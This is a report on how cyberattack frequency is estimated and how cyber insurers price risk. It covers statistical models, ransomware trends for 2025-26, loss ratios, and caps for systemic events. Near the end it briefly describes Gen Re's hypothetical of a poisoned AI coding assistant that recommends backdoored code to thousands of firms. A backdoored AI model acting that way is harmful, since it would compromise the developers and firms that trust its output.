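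The studies also disagree about whether attacks are becoming more common. This dispute is old. In *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions*, Leslie, Harang and colleagues (2019) noted that industry surveys usually reported rapid growth, while a 2015 analysis of recorded data breaches had found no increase in their size or frequency over a decade. A firm that doesn't know whether attacks are becoming more or less common can't adjust an outdated rate for the trend.

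### Why well-protected firms can look less safe

Even a perfect count of victims would not show how much a firm's defenses matter. To address this problem, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of attempts to quantify cyber risk (Woods and Böhme, 2021), proposes a causal model in which a firm's losses depend on how strongly attackers threaten it, how exposed it is, and how good its security is. The model treats these factors as latent, meaning that researchers cannot observe them directly and must infer them from indicators. For example, they might infer the level of security from how quickly a firm installs updates, how many of its systems face the internet unnecessarily, and whether its staff use a second login step.

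Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics can make security appear harmful when they leave out threat and exposure. In these spurious results, firms that spend more on security, or install more updates, suffer more break-ins. Suppose attackers heavily target 100 of 1,000 firms, and most of those 100 have responded by buying strong protection.

| | Strong protection | Weak protection |
|---|---|---|
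| Heavily targeted firms | 16 of 80 compromised (20%) | 8 of 20 compromised (40%) |
| Rarely targeted firms | 2 of 100 compromised (2%) | 32 of 800 compromised (4%) |
| All firms | 18 of 180 compromised (10%) | 40 of 820 compromised (5%) |

Protection halves the risk both for firms that attackers heavily target and for those they don't. But an analyst who sees only the bottom row will conclude that protection doubles the risk, because attackers heavily target 44% of the strongly protected firms and only about 2% of the weakly protected ones. Protection also looks harmful because firms often buy security after a break-in, and because firms with better monitoring discover break-ins that others never notice.

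Woods and Böhme found that indicators of security help explain which firms suffer break-ins once studies account for threat and exposure, especially when a study uses several indicators at once. They warn that looking at harms alone "breeds fatalism", because a list of losses doesn't show that anything a firm does makes a difference.

The correction depends on measuring threat accurately, and threat is the hardest of the three factors to observe. If a firm attracts attackers for a reason the researcher hasn't recorded, the comparison remains biased. Economists sometimes get around this by finding a government directive or other outside event that made some firms adopt controls for reasons unrelated to how attractive they are to attackers. Such events are rare, and they show the effect of controls only on the firms that adopted them in response.

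The model also matters when choosing a comparison group. *Cyber Risk Structure*, by the security company Trend Micro, separates attack pressure, exposure and damage in much the same way, and reports that organizations in the same industry vary substantially in both attack pressure and exposure. An average for hospitals may therefore be a poor estimate for any particular hospital, even if the average is right.

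### Clusters and changing rates

Even with a good count for the right kind of firm, an analyst who uses the Poisson formula to forecast next year's attacks must assume that attacks are independent and that their rate is constant. If the rate changes over time, so that past counts mislead about the future, the process is non-stationary. Attacks can also come in bursts while their long-run average stays the same, and a firm in the middle of a burst can easily mistake it for a permanent rise in its rate.

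Leslie and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, tested the Poisson assumption on 41 organizations that used the same security monitoring company. They counted an intrusion only if analysts had confirmed malicious software at work on an organization's computers. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, but the variance of these counts was much larger than their mean. A negative binomial distribution, which allows the extra variance, fitted the counts better. This distribution results when each organization has its own Poisson rate and those rates follow a gamma distribution.

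The better fit therefore doesn't show that any organization's rate was changing, because each of the 41 organizations could have had a constant rate, with some rates much higher than others. The number of times staff broke security rules was a consistent predictor of the number of intrusions, while the number of computers was not. But the monitoring company's analysts recorded both the violations and the intrusions, so they would tend to record more of each at an organization they watched more closely.

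To represent bursts, researchers often use a Hawkes process, in which each attack briefly raises the rate of further attacks. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, use the following version, starting from a quiet period:

Rate at time t = α + β × the sum, over all past attacks, of e^(−ξ × time since that attack)

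Here α is the base rate, β is the jump in the rate after each attack, and ξ is how fast the jump fades. In the main example, the base rate is 27 attempted attacks a year, each attack adds 9, and ξ is 15. An attack during a quiet period raises the rate from 27 to 36 a year. Half of that increase fades in about 17 days, though any new attack adds another 9.

Each attack directly triggers an average of β/ξ = 9/15 = 0.6 further attacks. Those trigger others, so each initial attack leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 attacks, including itself. The long-run average is 27 × 2.5 = 67.5 attacks a year. The first-year average is lower, at about 61, because the process starts with no earlier attacks to trigger new ones. The process is clustered but still stationary when β is smaller than ξ. If β were at least as large as ξ, each attack would directly trigger at least one more on average, and there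 would be no stable long-run rate.

Clustering makes the number of attacks vary more, even when the average is right. Over long periods, the variance of this process is 6.25 times that of a Poisson process with the same average, so the standard deviation is 2.5 times as large. Quiet months are also more common. A month that begins at the base rate has about a 10% chance of passing without an attack, compared with 0.4% for a Poisson process that averages 67.5 attacks a year. A firm that judges its new firewall by one month's attacks will often be wrong.

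There is good evidence of clustering in worldwide data on attacks. Callegaro and colleagues cite a study of threats to internet services that found contagion, and another in which Hawkes models represented the links between recorded data breaches more realistically than Poisson models did. For a single organization, they had no reliable estimates, so they chose values that give about 60 attacks a year, in line with an insurer's survey. Their example shows how clustering would affect a firm with those values, but no one has measured whether a typical firm has them.

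A good fit also doesn't establish that one attack causes the next. If somebody publishes a flaw in popular software and fifty gangs exploit it in the same week, a Hawkes model will fit the burst well, even though none of the attacks caused another. Jang and Oh (2020), in *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance*, therefore model both causes. Outside shocks raise the rates of two kinds of loss together, and each loss also raises the rate of more losses of its own kind. They consider Poisson models inadequate for cyber claims because a Poisson rate follows a fixed schedule and can't respond to events.

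These models let the attack rate change but assume that the rules governing the change stay constant. That is an improvement if the rules are stable, but α, β and ξ can drift just as a simple rate can. Callegaro and colleagues also assume that the rate of attacks doesn't depend on whether earlier attacks succeeded or on how much the firm spends on defense. In their model, better defenses only lower the chance that an attack succeeds. This assumption would fail if an attacker watched the defender and adjusted in response.

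### What thirteen years of losses show

In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) let the rate vary over time and examined how it had changed. They used a commercial dataset from Advisen, which gathers reports of cyber losses from the news, regulators and other public sources. The dataset held 132,126 events between 2008 and 2020, more than 80% of them in the United States. Only 3,792 of the events, less than 3%, recorded both a monetary loss and the company details the analysis required.

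For each kind of event, they fitted a Poisson model in which the logarithm of the rate changes steadily with time and depends on the company's size, industry and location. Extortion and phishing losses became more frequent over the period. Privacy violations, identity fraud, malicious data breaches and card skimming became less frequent. These make up most of the collection, so the total fell in the later years. A single trend for "cyber attacks" would have been wrong for almost every kind of attack. These differences may be one reason studies of broad categories contradict each other.

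Some of the decline may not be real. Malavasi and colleagues point out that reports arrive late, so the most recent years are always incomplete, and that companies avoid reporting incidents to protect their reputations. A collection of losses also omits companies that lost nothing, so it can show how the mix of recorded losses changed but not what share of all companies had a loss.

Loss sizes were even less regular. For malicious data breaches, the average loss was $24.9 million and the median was $530,000, because a few enormous losses dominated the average. Malavasi and colleagues describe large losses with a tail index, τ. For large y, the chance that a loss exceeds y falls in proportion to y^(−τ). Their typical estimates of τ were below 0.5. At τ = 0.5, a loss 100 times as large is only 10 times as rare, so the larger the losses, the more they contribute to the average. Whenever τ is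 1 or less, the average is infinite, and in practice the average recorded loss would keep climbing as more years of data came in.

Without a stable average loss to multiply by, even a perfect estimate of the attack rate can't give an expected yearly loss. But no company can lose an infinite amount, so the infinite average comes from extending a curve beyond any loss that could happen. The safer conclusion is that the average can't be reliably estimated from a few thousand records, because it depends on disasters too rare to appear in them.

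Malavasi and colleagues then asked which losses an insurer could cover. They imagined a large American financial company with $1 billion in capital and a policy that pays up to $100 million per loss. Privacy violations appeared insurable at a modest premium. For malicious breaches, the insurer would need capital of more than e^20 (nearly 500 million) times the company's wealth. For extortion, the requirement dropped within three years from about 1,100 times the company's wealth to a fraction of it. They concluded that no insurer could easily adjust its capital that fast.

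There is some reason to doubt the extreme figures. Insurers do sell cover against data breaches. The hypothetical policy also caps each payment, so the expected payments are finite however heavy the tail is, and the result therefore depends strongly on the assumed attitudes to risk. The extortion result also requires the tail index to change over time, but when Malavasi and colleagues compared versions of their severity model, the best one kept it constant. The differences between kinds of loss are better supported than the exact wealth an insurer would need.

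### Ransomware in 2025 and 2026

Ransomware is a good test of whether attack rates stay the same because the harm is specific and many organizations count it. Gangs often steal files before locking them, then post victims' names on "leak sites" to pressure them to pay, and trackers count those names.

Ransomware trackers report similar totals for 2025 but different growth since 2024. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* counts 7,419 attacks worldwide, up 32%, and the GRIT threat report, as described in TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds*, counts 7,515 victims, up 58%. The difference in growth comes almost entirely from the 2024 totals. Comparitech counted 5,631 attacks that year, while GRIT's growth rate implies only about 4,760 victims. According to Tech Newsday's *Ransomware attacks jumped more than 50% in 2025, report finds*, the security company Emsisoft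 also found growth of more than 50%. Black Kite's *2026 Ransomware Report* (2026) counts 7,551 victims from April 2025 to March 2026, up 24.9% from 6,046 a year earlier.

Chance can't explain even the smaller increases if attacks are independent and the rate is constant. Two yearly counts of about this size from the same Poisson process would typically differ by about 115, but Comparitech's differ by 1,788. Yearly counts would vary more if attacks came in clusters, but Black Kite's count has risen for four years in a row, which looks more like a trend than a burst.

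Over shorter periods, the direction is less clear. The number of victims in the last quarter of 2025 was up 50% on the previous quarter and 40% on the previous year, according to figures from the security company ReliaQuest in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups*. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 victims in the first quarter of 2026, fewer than in one earlier first quarter, and described the long growth trend as stabilizing. The security company Kaspersky reported a decline in attacks, according to TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* (2026). Growth also varied by region. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) puts the year's increase in Asia-Pacific at 59%, to more than 760 organizations.

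All the leak-site counts rely on the criminals' own claims, which CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) warns may include duplicates, disputed cases and old incidents. The targets had confirmed only 1,173 of Comparitech's 7,419 attacks, or 16%. Victims who pay quickly may never appear, which can distort the trend as well as the level. Suppose that gangs attack 10,000 firms every year and post the name of every victim who refuses to pay. If the share who pay falls from 50% to 35%, the number of names rises by 30%, from 5,000 to 6,500, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. Comparitech recorded an increase of about the same size.

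The gangs changed much faster than the totals. Several large groups closed during 2025, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* found 14 new groups in the third quarter. Of the 85 leak sites it tracked, 47 had posted fewer than ten victims. By early 2026 the market had concentrated again, and ten groups accounted for 71% of victims. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that Black Kite counted 61 groups entering the market in the year to March 2026, and 146 active by June. Tech Newsday explains that police takedowns have brought no lasting drop because the people behind a broken-up group often return under another name.

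A forecast of the total would thus have been tolerable after a year, even though a forecast for any one gang would have been nearly worthless. Assuming that 2025 would repeat 2024 would have given a total that was too low by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.6. That error would be expensive for an insurer with thin margins, but it is far smaller than the more than 300-fold gap between the American and Belgian estimates. A firm that borrows a rate therefore risks a larger error by choosing the wrong kind of study than by using last year's figures.

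The methods of attack also shifted. In the survey for Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), exploited software flaws accounted for 18% of ransomware attacks, down 14 percentage points in a year, while malicious email and phishing together accounted for half. A firm that based its estimate on how fast it fixes software flaws would have been measuring its defense against a shrinking share of attacks.

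The counts don't show that AI tools caused the growth. There is evidence that attackers use AI. DLA Piper describes criminals repurposing developers' AI tools to scout targets, collect passwords and exploit flaws. It also describes an autonomous AI agent, released in January 2026, whose weaknesses let attackers steal credentials from people who had installed it. But we can't tell from these examples how many attacks would have happened without AI, and leak sites list victims, not the tools the gangs used. The growth also began years before the agent was released, and Check Point saw the total level off in the first quarter of 2026, when AI tools were better than ever. AI may still have had an effect, since the total might have fallen without it. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar gangs or similar kinds of attack with and without the tools.

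### Estimating from current conditions

If past counts go out of date, an analyst can try to estimate the likelihood of an attack from the present state of the firm. Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025, revised 2026), build an "exposure profile" out of a firm's records of its devices, accounts, updates and activity logs, together with public information about software flaws and attack methods. They condense the profile into four scores between 0 and 1. Exposure (E) and the attacker's motivation (M) make incidents more likely. Traceability (T), the ability to see what is happening on the network, and up-to-date systems (U) make them less likely. With equal weights, the overall score L satisfies

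L / (1 − L) = (E × M) / (T × U)

One public agency in the study scored 0.668 for exposure, 0.646 for motivation, 0.274 for traceability and 0.201 for updates. The right-hand side of the equation is then about 7.8, which gives L = 0.887. After the agency registered most of its unknown devices, cut the number of privileged accounts from 71 to 24 and extended its logging, L fell to 0.255.

Corona-Fraga and colleagues tried the method in 15 organizations between August 2024 and August 2025. Before any changes, organizations with higher scores had more incidents (correlation 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.91). After the organizations adopted the controls the method recommended, incidents fell by an average of 35%.

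The correlation is encouraging, but it compares scores and incidents from the same period, so it doesn't show that the score predicts later incidents. The 35% reduction is harder to interpret. There was no comparison group, and Corona-Fraga and colleagues acknowledge that any structured security program might have had the same effect. Logging coverage also rose sharply, from below 10% to above 94% in the public agency, so the organizations were detecting incidents differently before and after. And if some of them joined after a period with unusually many incidents, their numbers would probably have fallen anyway.

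The results for the four financial firms suggest that a change in the score is a poor guide to a change in the rate. Their scores fell by about half (in one firm, from 0.391 to 0.193), but each recorded just one fewer incident over six months than before, such as 10 instead of 11. The public agency had 24 incidents in six months with its improved score of 0.255, more than twice as many as that financial firm had with its original score of 0.391. Corona-Fraga and colleagues say that L is an indicator for comparing and monitoring organizations, not an exact probability. An analyst therefore can't use L as a rate in FAIR without first working out how many incidents each score corresponds to. That relationship seems to differ between organizations and to shift when defenses change.

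The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each publicly known software flaw within 30 days. This is narrower than a firm's yearly attack rate, and much easier to check because the period is short and there are so many flaws. But the check covers only exploitation that somebody notices, so if a spy agency uses a flaw undetected, a high estimate for that flaw will count as a false alarm.

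Corona-Fraga and colleagues point out that EPSS scores individual flaws and doesn't account for how attractive a particular organization is or how it has set up its systems. Suppose a firm has 200 unfixed flaws, each with a score of 1%. If the flaws were independent, there would be an 87% chance of attackers exploiting at least one of them somewhere within the month. The chance of that happening at this firm could be far lower, and EPSS provides no way to convert one probability into the other. It also can't predict attacks that need no software flaw, such as a phone call that persuades an employee to reset a password. EPSS is useful for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the exposure profile uses it as one input.

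## How do insurers price attacks when the rate can change?

Insurers have sold cover against cyberattacks since the late 1990s. They have to price next year's cover before anyone knows how many attacks there will be, and they bear the loss if the price is too low. Like FAIR analysts, they estimate how often losses happen and how large they are, but for thousands of customers at once.

### The frequency-severity model

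In all lines of business, actuaries rely on the frequency-severity model, which Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, apply to cyberattacks. A group of customers makes a random number of claims N in a year, and each claim has a random size Y. Actuaries usually assume that the sizes all come from one distribution, and that they depend neither on each other nor on N. It follows that

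Expected total = E[N] × E[Y]

Variance of the total = E[N] × Var(Y) + Var(N) × E[Y]²

The premium is the customer's share of the expected total plus a loading, an extra amount that protects the insurer in bad years. In practice, the loading must also cover expenses and profit.

In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re published a hypothetical example in which an insurer has sold 10,000 policies to mid-sized firms at an average premium of $15,000, for a total of $150 million. Each year about 2% of the customers suffer a contained incident, such as ransomware on a single network. The insurer therefore expects 200 claims a year averaging $250,000, or $50 million in all. That is $5,000 per policy, which leaves $10,000 of the average premium for the loading.

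Pooling makes the total cost of attacks more predictable, as well as their number. Suppose individual claims have a standard deviation of $500,000. A single firm can't plan around its average yearly loss of $5,000, because the standard deviation is about $79,000, nearly 16 times as large. For all the insurer's customers together, the standard deviation is $7.9 million, only 16% of the expected $50 million. The insurer can plan for yearly claims of between $34 million and $66 million.

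The assumption that claim numbers and sizes are unrelated is doubtful. Awiszus and colleagues cite a study of hacking breaches in which frequency and severity tended to rise together, and suggest that firms with weak defenses suffer both more breaches and worse ones. Suppose half of the 10,000 customers have a 1% rate and claims of $100,000, while the other half have a 3% rate and claims of $300,000. The insurer still receives 200 claims averaging $250,000, so its total cost is the same. But the safer firms cost it $1,000 a year each on average, and the others cost $9,000. If everyone pays the same premium, a competitor can win the safer firms with a lower price, leaving the insurer with the expensive ones. Insurers therefore try to group customers by risk and price each group separately.

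### From a base rate to a premium

The sorting is visible in documents that many American insurers must file with state regulators. In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) collected the pricing rules that 26 cyber insurance programs filed in California between 2008 and 2018. An insurer usually starts with a base rate that depends on the customer's revenue. It then multiplies that rate by factors for the deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays), the limit (the most the insurer will pay) and how hazardous the customer's industry is.

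Under one set of rules, the base rate for a retailer with $50 million in revenue is $5,225. A $25,000 deductible multiplies this by 0.95, while a $1 million limit and an average hazard class leave it unchanged, so the premium is $4,964. The hazard class factor ranges from 0.804 for the safest class to 1.905 for the riskiest.

Insurers multiply the premium by further factors for security controls, such as encryption or privacy procedures. The underwriter, the employee who decides on the application, can often choose a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Two such choices could put the retailer's premium anywhere from about $2,800 to $7,800. Woods and colleagues could not compare insurers' discounts for controls because insurers named and grouped the controls too differently. They could not compare industries either, because the insurers had no common way to classify them. Revenue was easier to compare,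 and some insurers charged their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest.

A factor as precise as 1.905 may rest on thin evidence. Woods and Wolff, in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, quote Ty Sagalow, who helped design an early policy at the insurer AIG. His team asked technology executives how an attack that shuts down a website would compare with a fire in frequency and recovery time, and he admitted that the answer was "a complete guess". In later filings, insurers told regulators that they had used surveys, competitors' prices, rates from other kinds of insurance, and their underwriters' experience. One insurer had received no claims in three years. The base premiums for cyber liability in the 26 filings ranged from $1,196 to $21,084.

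### Reading a loss rate from a price

Woods and colleagues reasoned that these prices might still contain information, much as betting odds do. They used 6,828 prices, each for a different combination of insurer, limit and deductible, to infer the losses the insurers seemed to expect.

The method depends on how the price changes with the limit. In the example above, raising the limit from $1 million to $2 million adds 13.2% to the premium, or $655. If the added premium equals the expected payout, the yearly chance of a loss exceeding a given amount between $1 million and $2 million, averaged over that range, is $655 divided by $1 million, or about 0.066%. The third million adds $561, which implies 0.056%. The small difference suggests that the insurer expects a loss that passes $1 million to have a good chance of passing $2 million.

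Woods and colleagues estimated the whole loss distribution at once, rather than one layer at a time. They guessed its shape, calculated the price it implied for every combination, and had a search program adjust the guess until the calculated prices came close to the real ones. They tried six families of distributions for each insurer. The gamma distribution fitted best for 16 of the 26, with an average error of 22% across all 26. They then averaged the 26 best fits. The result's name refers to Francis Galton, who combined visitors' guesses at a county fair to estimate the weight of an ox.

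For the retailer with $50 million in revenue, the combined distribution gives a 2.3% yearly chance of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000 a year. The expected loss is not credible. More than half of it comes from a single insurer's prices, which Woods and colleagues fitted with an extremely heavy-tailed distribution, and 54% comes from losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. The problem is the same as with the infinite average loss for data breaches. The curve extends to losses larger than any that could happen, and in this case also larger than any the insurers had priced.

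The 2.3% estimate is more reliable because many of the policies cover losses in at least part of that range. But Woods and colleagues treated the whole premium as expected loss, leaving nothing for expenses and profit. They acknowledge that this makes the estimates too high and explain how to correct them. According to Woods and Wolff, the median American cyber insurer spent 35% of its premiums on claims in 2018. If these policies had the same ratio, the estimated chance would fall from 2.3% to about 0.8%.

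Even a corrected figure would measure what insurers believed, and they may all have been wrong in the same direction. Woods and colleagues warn that insurers belong to tight professional networks, so averaging 26 prices may not cancel their errors. Some insurers may also have deliberately charged too little, to collect claims data or to balance their exposure to natural disasters. Others may file one price with the regulator and quote another after the underwriter adjusts it.

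Such beliefs can also go out of date quickly. In the filings, fourteen of the insurers sold ransomware cover as an addition to the basic policy, at an average price of $843, while cyber liability cover averaged $7,211. Within two years of the last filing, in December 2018, ransomware had become the insurers' largest source of losses.

### How insurers live with a changing rate

An insurer can price attacks even when the rate changes, as long as it notices the change soon enough to raise its prices before its money runs out.

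In Gen Re's example, a Poisson model predicts an average of 200 claims a year, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the insurer would receive about 400 claims, 14 standard deviations more than expected, which chance could not plausibly explain. If customers reported their losses promptly, the insurer would have strong evidence after just one month, when it would have received about 33 claims instead of 17, a difference of 4 standard deviations.

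A single customer would learn almost nothing about the change from its own record. Its chance of getting through the year without an incident would fall from 98% to 96%. If it did have an incident, it couldn't tell whether the rate had changed or it had been unlucky, because an incident would be only about twice as likely under the new rate as under the old one.

The insurer's advantage shrinks if attacks come in clusters. In the Norwegian monitoring data, the variance in the number of affected machines was about 37 times what it would be if machines were affected independently. If claims clustered that strongly, 400 claims would be only 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the insurer might not be able to tell a higher rate from a bad year. Claims probably cluster less than that, since separate firms share fewer weaknesses than machines in one organization do.

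The insurer could also survive the doubled rate. Claims would rise from $50 million to $100 million, still less than the $150 million in premiums, though expenses might use up the rest. Most policies last a year, so the insurer could raise its price at renewal. It would have to charge $30,000 per policy instead of $15,000 to restore the original ratio of claims to premiums. It wouldn't need to know why attacks had become more frequent or whether they would stay that way, because it could change the price again the following year.

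Besides raising the price, an insurer can reduce the limit, raise the deductible, or refuse customers who lack certain controls. Woods and Wolff report that insurers made cover conditional on a second login step and on software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. As in the FAIR example, controls that halve susceptibility can offset a doubling of attempts. One insurer that scanned its customers' networks from outside and warned them about weaknesses reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. It's hard to say how much of the drop the scans caused without a comparison with customers who received no warnings.

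Competition limits all of these options. Before the ransomware surge, customers could choose the insurer with the shortest questionnaire and the fewest demands, and Woods and Wolff describe a race to the bottom. An insurer that notices attacks have become more frequent may be unable to raise its prices if its rivals haven't noticed or will accept temporary losses to gain customers.

### The ransomware surge and the market in 2026

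The surge that began around 2019 tested this ability to adjust. The average loss ratio of American cyber insurers, which is the cost of claims divided by premiums, rose from 48% in 2018 and 2019 to 73% in 2020, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence figures cited in Banham (2023), *Ransoming the Insurance Industry*. The average claim grew from $48,709 in 2019 to $74,354 in 2020, according to figures from the broker Aon reported in Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges*. For each dollar of premium, AIG spent 36 cents on cyber claims in 2018 and $1.31 in 2021.

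Insurers raised their prices quickly. Premiums in the third quarter of 2021 were on average 96% higher than a year earlier, Banham reports. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), from the association of American state insurance regulators, puts the year's growth in total premiums at 61%. Among insurers based in the United States, premiums rose by 75% while the number of policies fell by 7%, so the average policy cost nearly 90% more. Insurers also lowered their limits, raised the share of each loss that customers had to pay, and chose customers more carefully, an AM Best analyst explains in *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022*. (AM Best rates the financial strength of insurers.)

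The table combines premiums for US-based insurers with estimated loss ratios. The premiums up to 2024 are the regulators' figures. The loss ratios for 2021 and 2022 are Aon's, from Ayers (2023), *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*. The other loss ratios are AM Best's, from Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023*, Reinsurance News, and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). The last article is also the source of the 2025 premiums. The estimates aren't perfectly comparable, since AM Best put the loss ratio at 67% and S&P put it at 73% for the same year.

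| Year | Premiums | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.8 billion | 67% |
| 2021 | $4.8 billion | 67% |
| 2022 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2023 | $7.2 billion | 42% |
| 2024 | $7.1 billion | 49% |
| 2025 | $7.5 billion | 53% |

The insurers recovered within about two years, but they may have been lucky. Ransomware attacks worldwide fell by 20% in 2022, according to Reuters' *Cyber insurance rates drop 10% in June* (2023). Woods and Wolff couldn't tell whether insurers' results improved because of stricter security requirements or because of events like the war in Ukraine, which disrupted the gangs. Most insurers had not predicted the surge, and one told researchers that its new ransomware model came "from my understanding and not from real data".

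Since 2023, prices have fallen while losses have risen. American insurers received nearly 50,000 cyber claims in 2024, almost 40% more than the year before, while total premiums fell for the first time. *Cyber Insurance Market Update*, from the broker Lockton, describes a surge of incidents in 2025 and an 11% average fall in premiums. Even the attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did not push prices up, in part because some of 2025's prominent victims had little or no insurance, according to S&P Global.

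Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026), a reinsurance broker's study of the price cycle, attributes the fall in prices mainly to competition. In 2023 and 2024, insurers got ready to sell far more cover because they expected growth outside the United States and among smaller firms. Growth was slower than they had hoped, so they competed for existing customers. Anyone inferring attack rates from premiums with the method used on the California filings would therefore mistake the lower prices of 2023 to 2026 for a lower rate of loss, at a time when claims were becoming more frequent.

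Howden Re also explains why insurers may respond more slowly than they did last time. Most ransomware losses from 2019 to 2021 were the customers' own costs, such as ransoms and lost business, and insurers settled those claims fairly quickly. More of today's claims come from third parties, such as people who sue a firm after thieves copy their records, and can take years to settle. The earlier calculation, in which an insurer notices a doubled rate within a month, doesn't work for such claims.

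Insurance prices can take years to respond to losses. Prices for company directors' insurance kept falling while claims and expenses together averaged 170% of premiums over five years. In cyber insurance, third-party claims were growing by 30%, according to an AM Best study covered in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). American cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by March 2026.

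Cyber insurance prices were falling more slowly by the autumn. Figures from the broker Marsh show that they fell 4% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, but were flat in the United States (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global Ratings considers it more likely that insurers will raise prices gradually and stay profitable than that they will keep charging too little until losses force a sharp correction like that of 2021. The business was still profitable in July, when AM Best published a stable outlook for it, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

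### Risks that pooling can't remove

Pooling and repricing work well against some risks and badly against others. Awiszus and colleagues divide cyber risks into three classes by how one firm's losses are connected to another's.

Idiosyncratic risks affect firms independently, as when an employee's mistake exposes a customer list. The frequency-severity model works best for these risks. It works even if the rate changes over time, as long as the rate follows a schedule that actuaries can estimate.

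Systematic risks come from conditions that many firms share, such as their software, their industry or an improvement in attackers' tools. Suppose the rate in Gen Re's example is 1% in a good year and 3% in a bad year, with equal probability. The insurer still expects 200 claims on average, but it will usually get about 100 or about 300. Selling a million policies instead of 10,000 wouldn't help, because a bad year would still bring about three times as many claims as a good one. Awiszus and colleagues recommend modeling such risks with a Cox process, which is a Poisson process whose rate is random and depends on the shared conditions. The insurer can still calculate a price if it knows how those conditions vary, but it needs a larger loading and more capital.

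Systemic risks spread from one firm to another or depend on how people respond to each other. Awiszus and colleagues give the examples of worms (malicious programs that copy themselves between computers) and attacks on a supplier that reach its customers. A systematic risk can become systemic. For example, a flaw in common software is systematic while separate gangs exploit it, but becomes systemic once somebody writes a worm that uses it to spread between firms.

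The frequency-severity model fails for systemic events because the insurer can no longer estimate the rate of claims firm by firm. A worm's chance of hitting one customer depends on whether it has hit that customer's suppliers and partners, so the insurer would need to know how the firms are connected. A book of policies could produce 200 claims every year for a decade and then 4,000 in a day, and the insurer could learn almost nothing from the ten ordinary years about how often such a day comes. Repricing doesn't help, because the insurer may be insolvent before the next renewal.

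Awiszus and colleagues suggest modeling how infections spread through networks and using game theory for the strategic choices. Network models can show how far an attack would spread once it began, but they still require an estimate of how often somebody will start one.

### Caps and exclusions in place of a rate

Gen Re extends its example to an event of this kind, in which programmers at 4,000 of the 10,000 customers use the same AI coding assistant and somebody has poisoned the underlying model so that it recommends code with a backdoor. No insurer has a record of such a loss. Gen Re argues that its probability is impossible to estimate, not just small, as with Knight's uncertainty and Ellsberg's second urn.

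The insurer does know the most it could have to pay. With a limit of $2 million per policy, an attack on all 4,000 customers could cost $8 billion, or 53 years of premiums. The insurer can lower this figure with a sub-limit, which is a smaller cap on one kind of loss. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, an attack on all 4,000 customers through that supplier would cost the insurer at most $400 million.

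| Terms | Largest payout from the poisoned assistant | Share of one year's premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Full $2 million limit | $8 billion | 5,333% |
| $100,000 sub-limit | $400 million | 267% |

The sub-limit also fits the cap on the insurer's own reinsurance. Cyber insurers often pass on a fixed share of their premiums and losses to a reinsurer, and many of these contracts cap the reinsurer's payments at about 300% of the premiums passed on. In the example, the $400 million plus the ordinary $50 million in claims comes to $450 million, which is 300% of the year's premiums.

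To set the cap, the insurer has to know which customers depend on which suppliers. If it overlooks a supplier that more than 4,000 customers share, an event could cost more than $400 million. But if the sub-limit applies to any widespread event, an event that hit all 10,000 customers could cost at most $1 billion. Model wording for such clauses defines a widespread event by the number of outside computer systems affected, with a suggested threshold of five that each insurer can change.

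As Gen Re says, calculating the cap requires no probability, but the insurer still has to decide whether $150 million in premiums is enough for what it has promised. Ordinary claims leave $100 million a year before expenses, which would pay for an $8 billion event once in 80 years or a $400 million event once in 4 years. An insurer can be much more confident that the poisoned assistant is rarer than once in 4 years than that it is rarer than once in 80, so with the cap, a very rough estimate of the rate is good enough.

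Some investors put a price on large cyber disasters by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose money if a defined disaster happens. The cyber bonds that Howden Re compares paid investors between 7% and 13.25% a year for the risk, while the modeled expected loss was about 2.5% a year or less. This shows that people will trade on an estimated probability if the payment is several times the expected loss, but not that the estimate is right. Gen Re objects that part of any such estimate rests on assumptions, and that no model covers events outside its scenarios. The market is also tiny. By mid-July 2026, S&P Global Ratings had counted only one new cyber bond that year, for $35 million.

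The insurance market Lloyd's of London goes further by requiring its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks, in addition to any exclusion for war. Like the sub-limit, this exclusion limits insurers' exposure to a risk they can't price. They don't have to estimate how often a government will decide to sabotage foreign companies, which may depend on a diplomatic crisis that hasn't happened yet.

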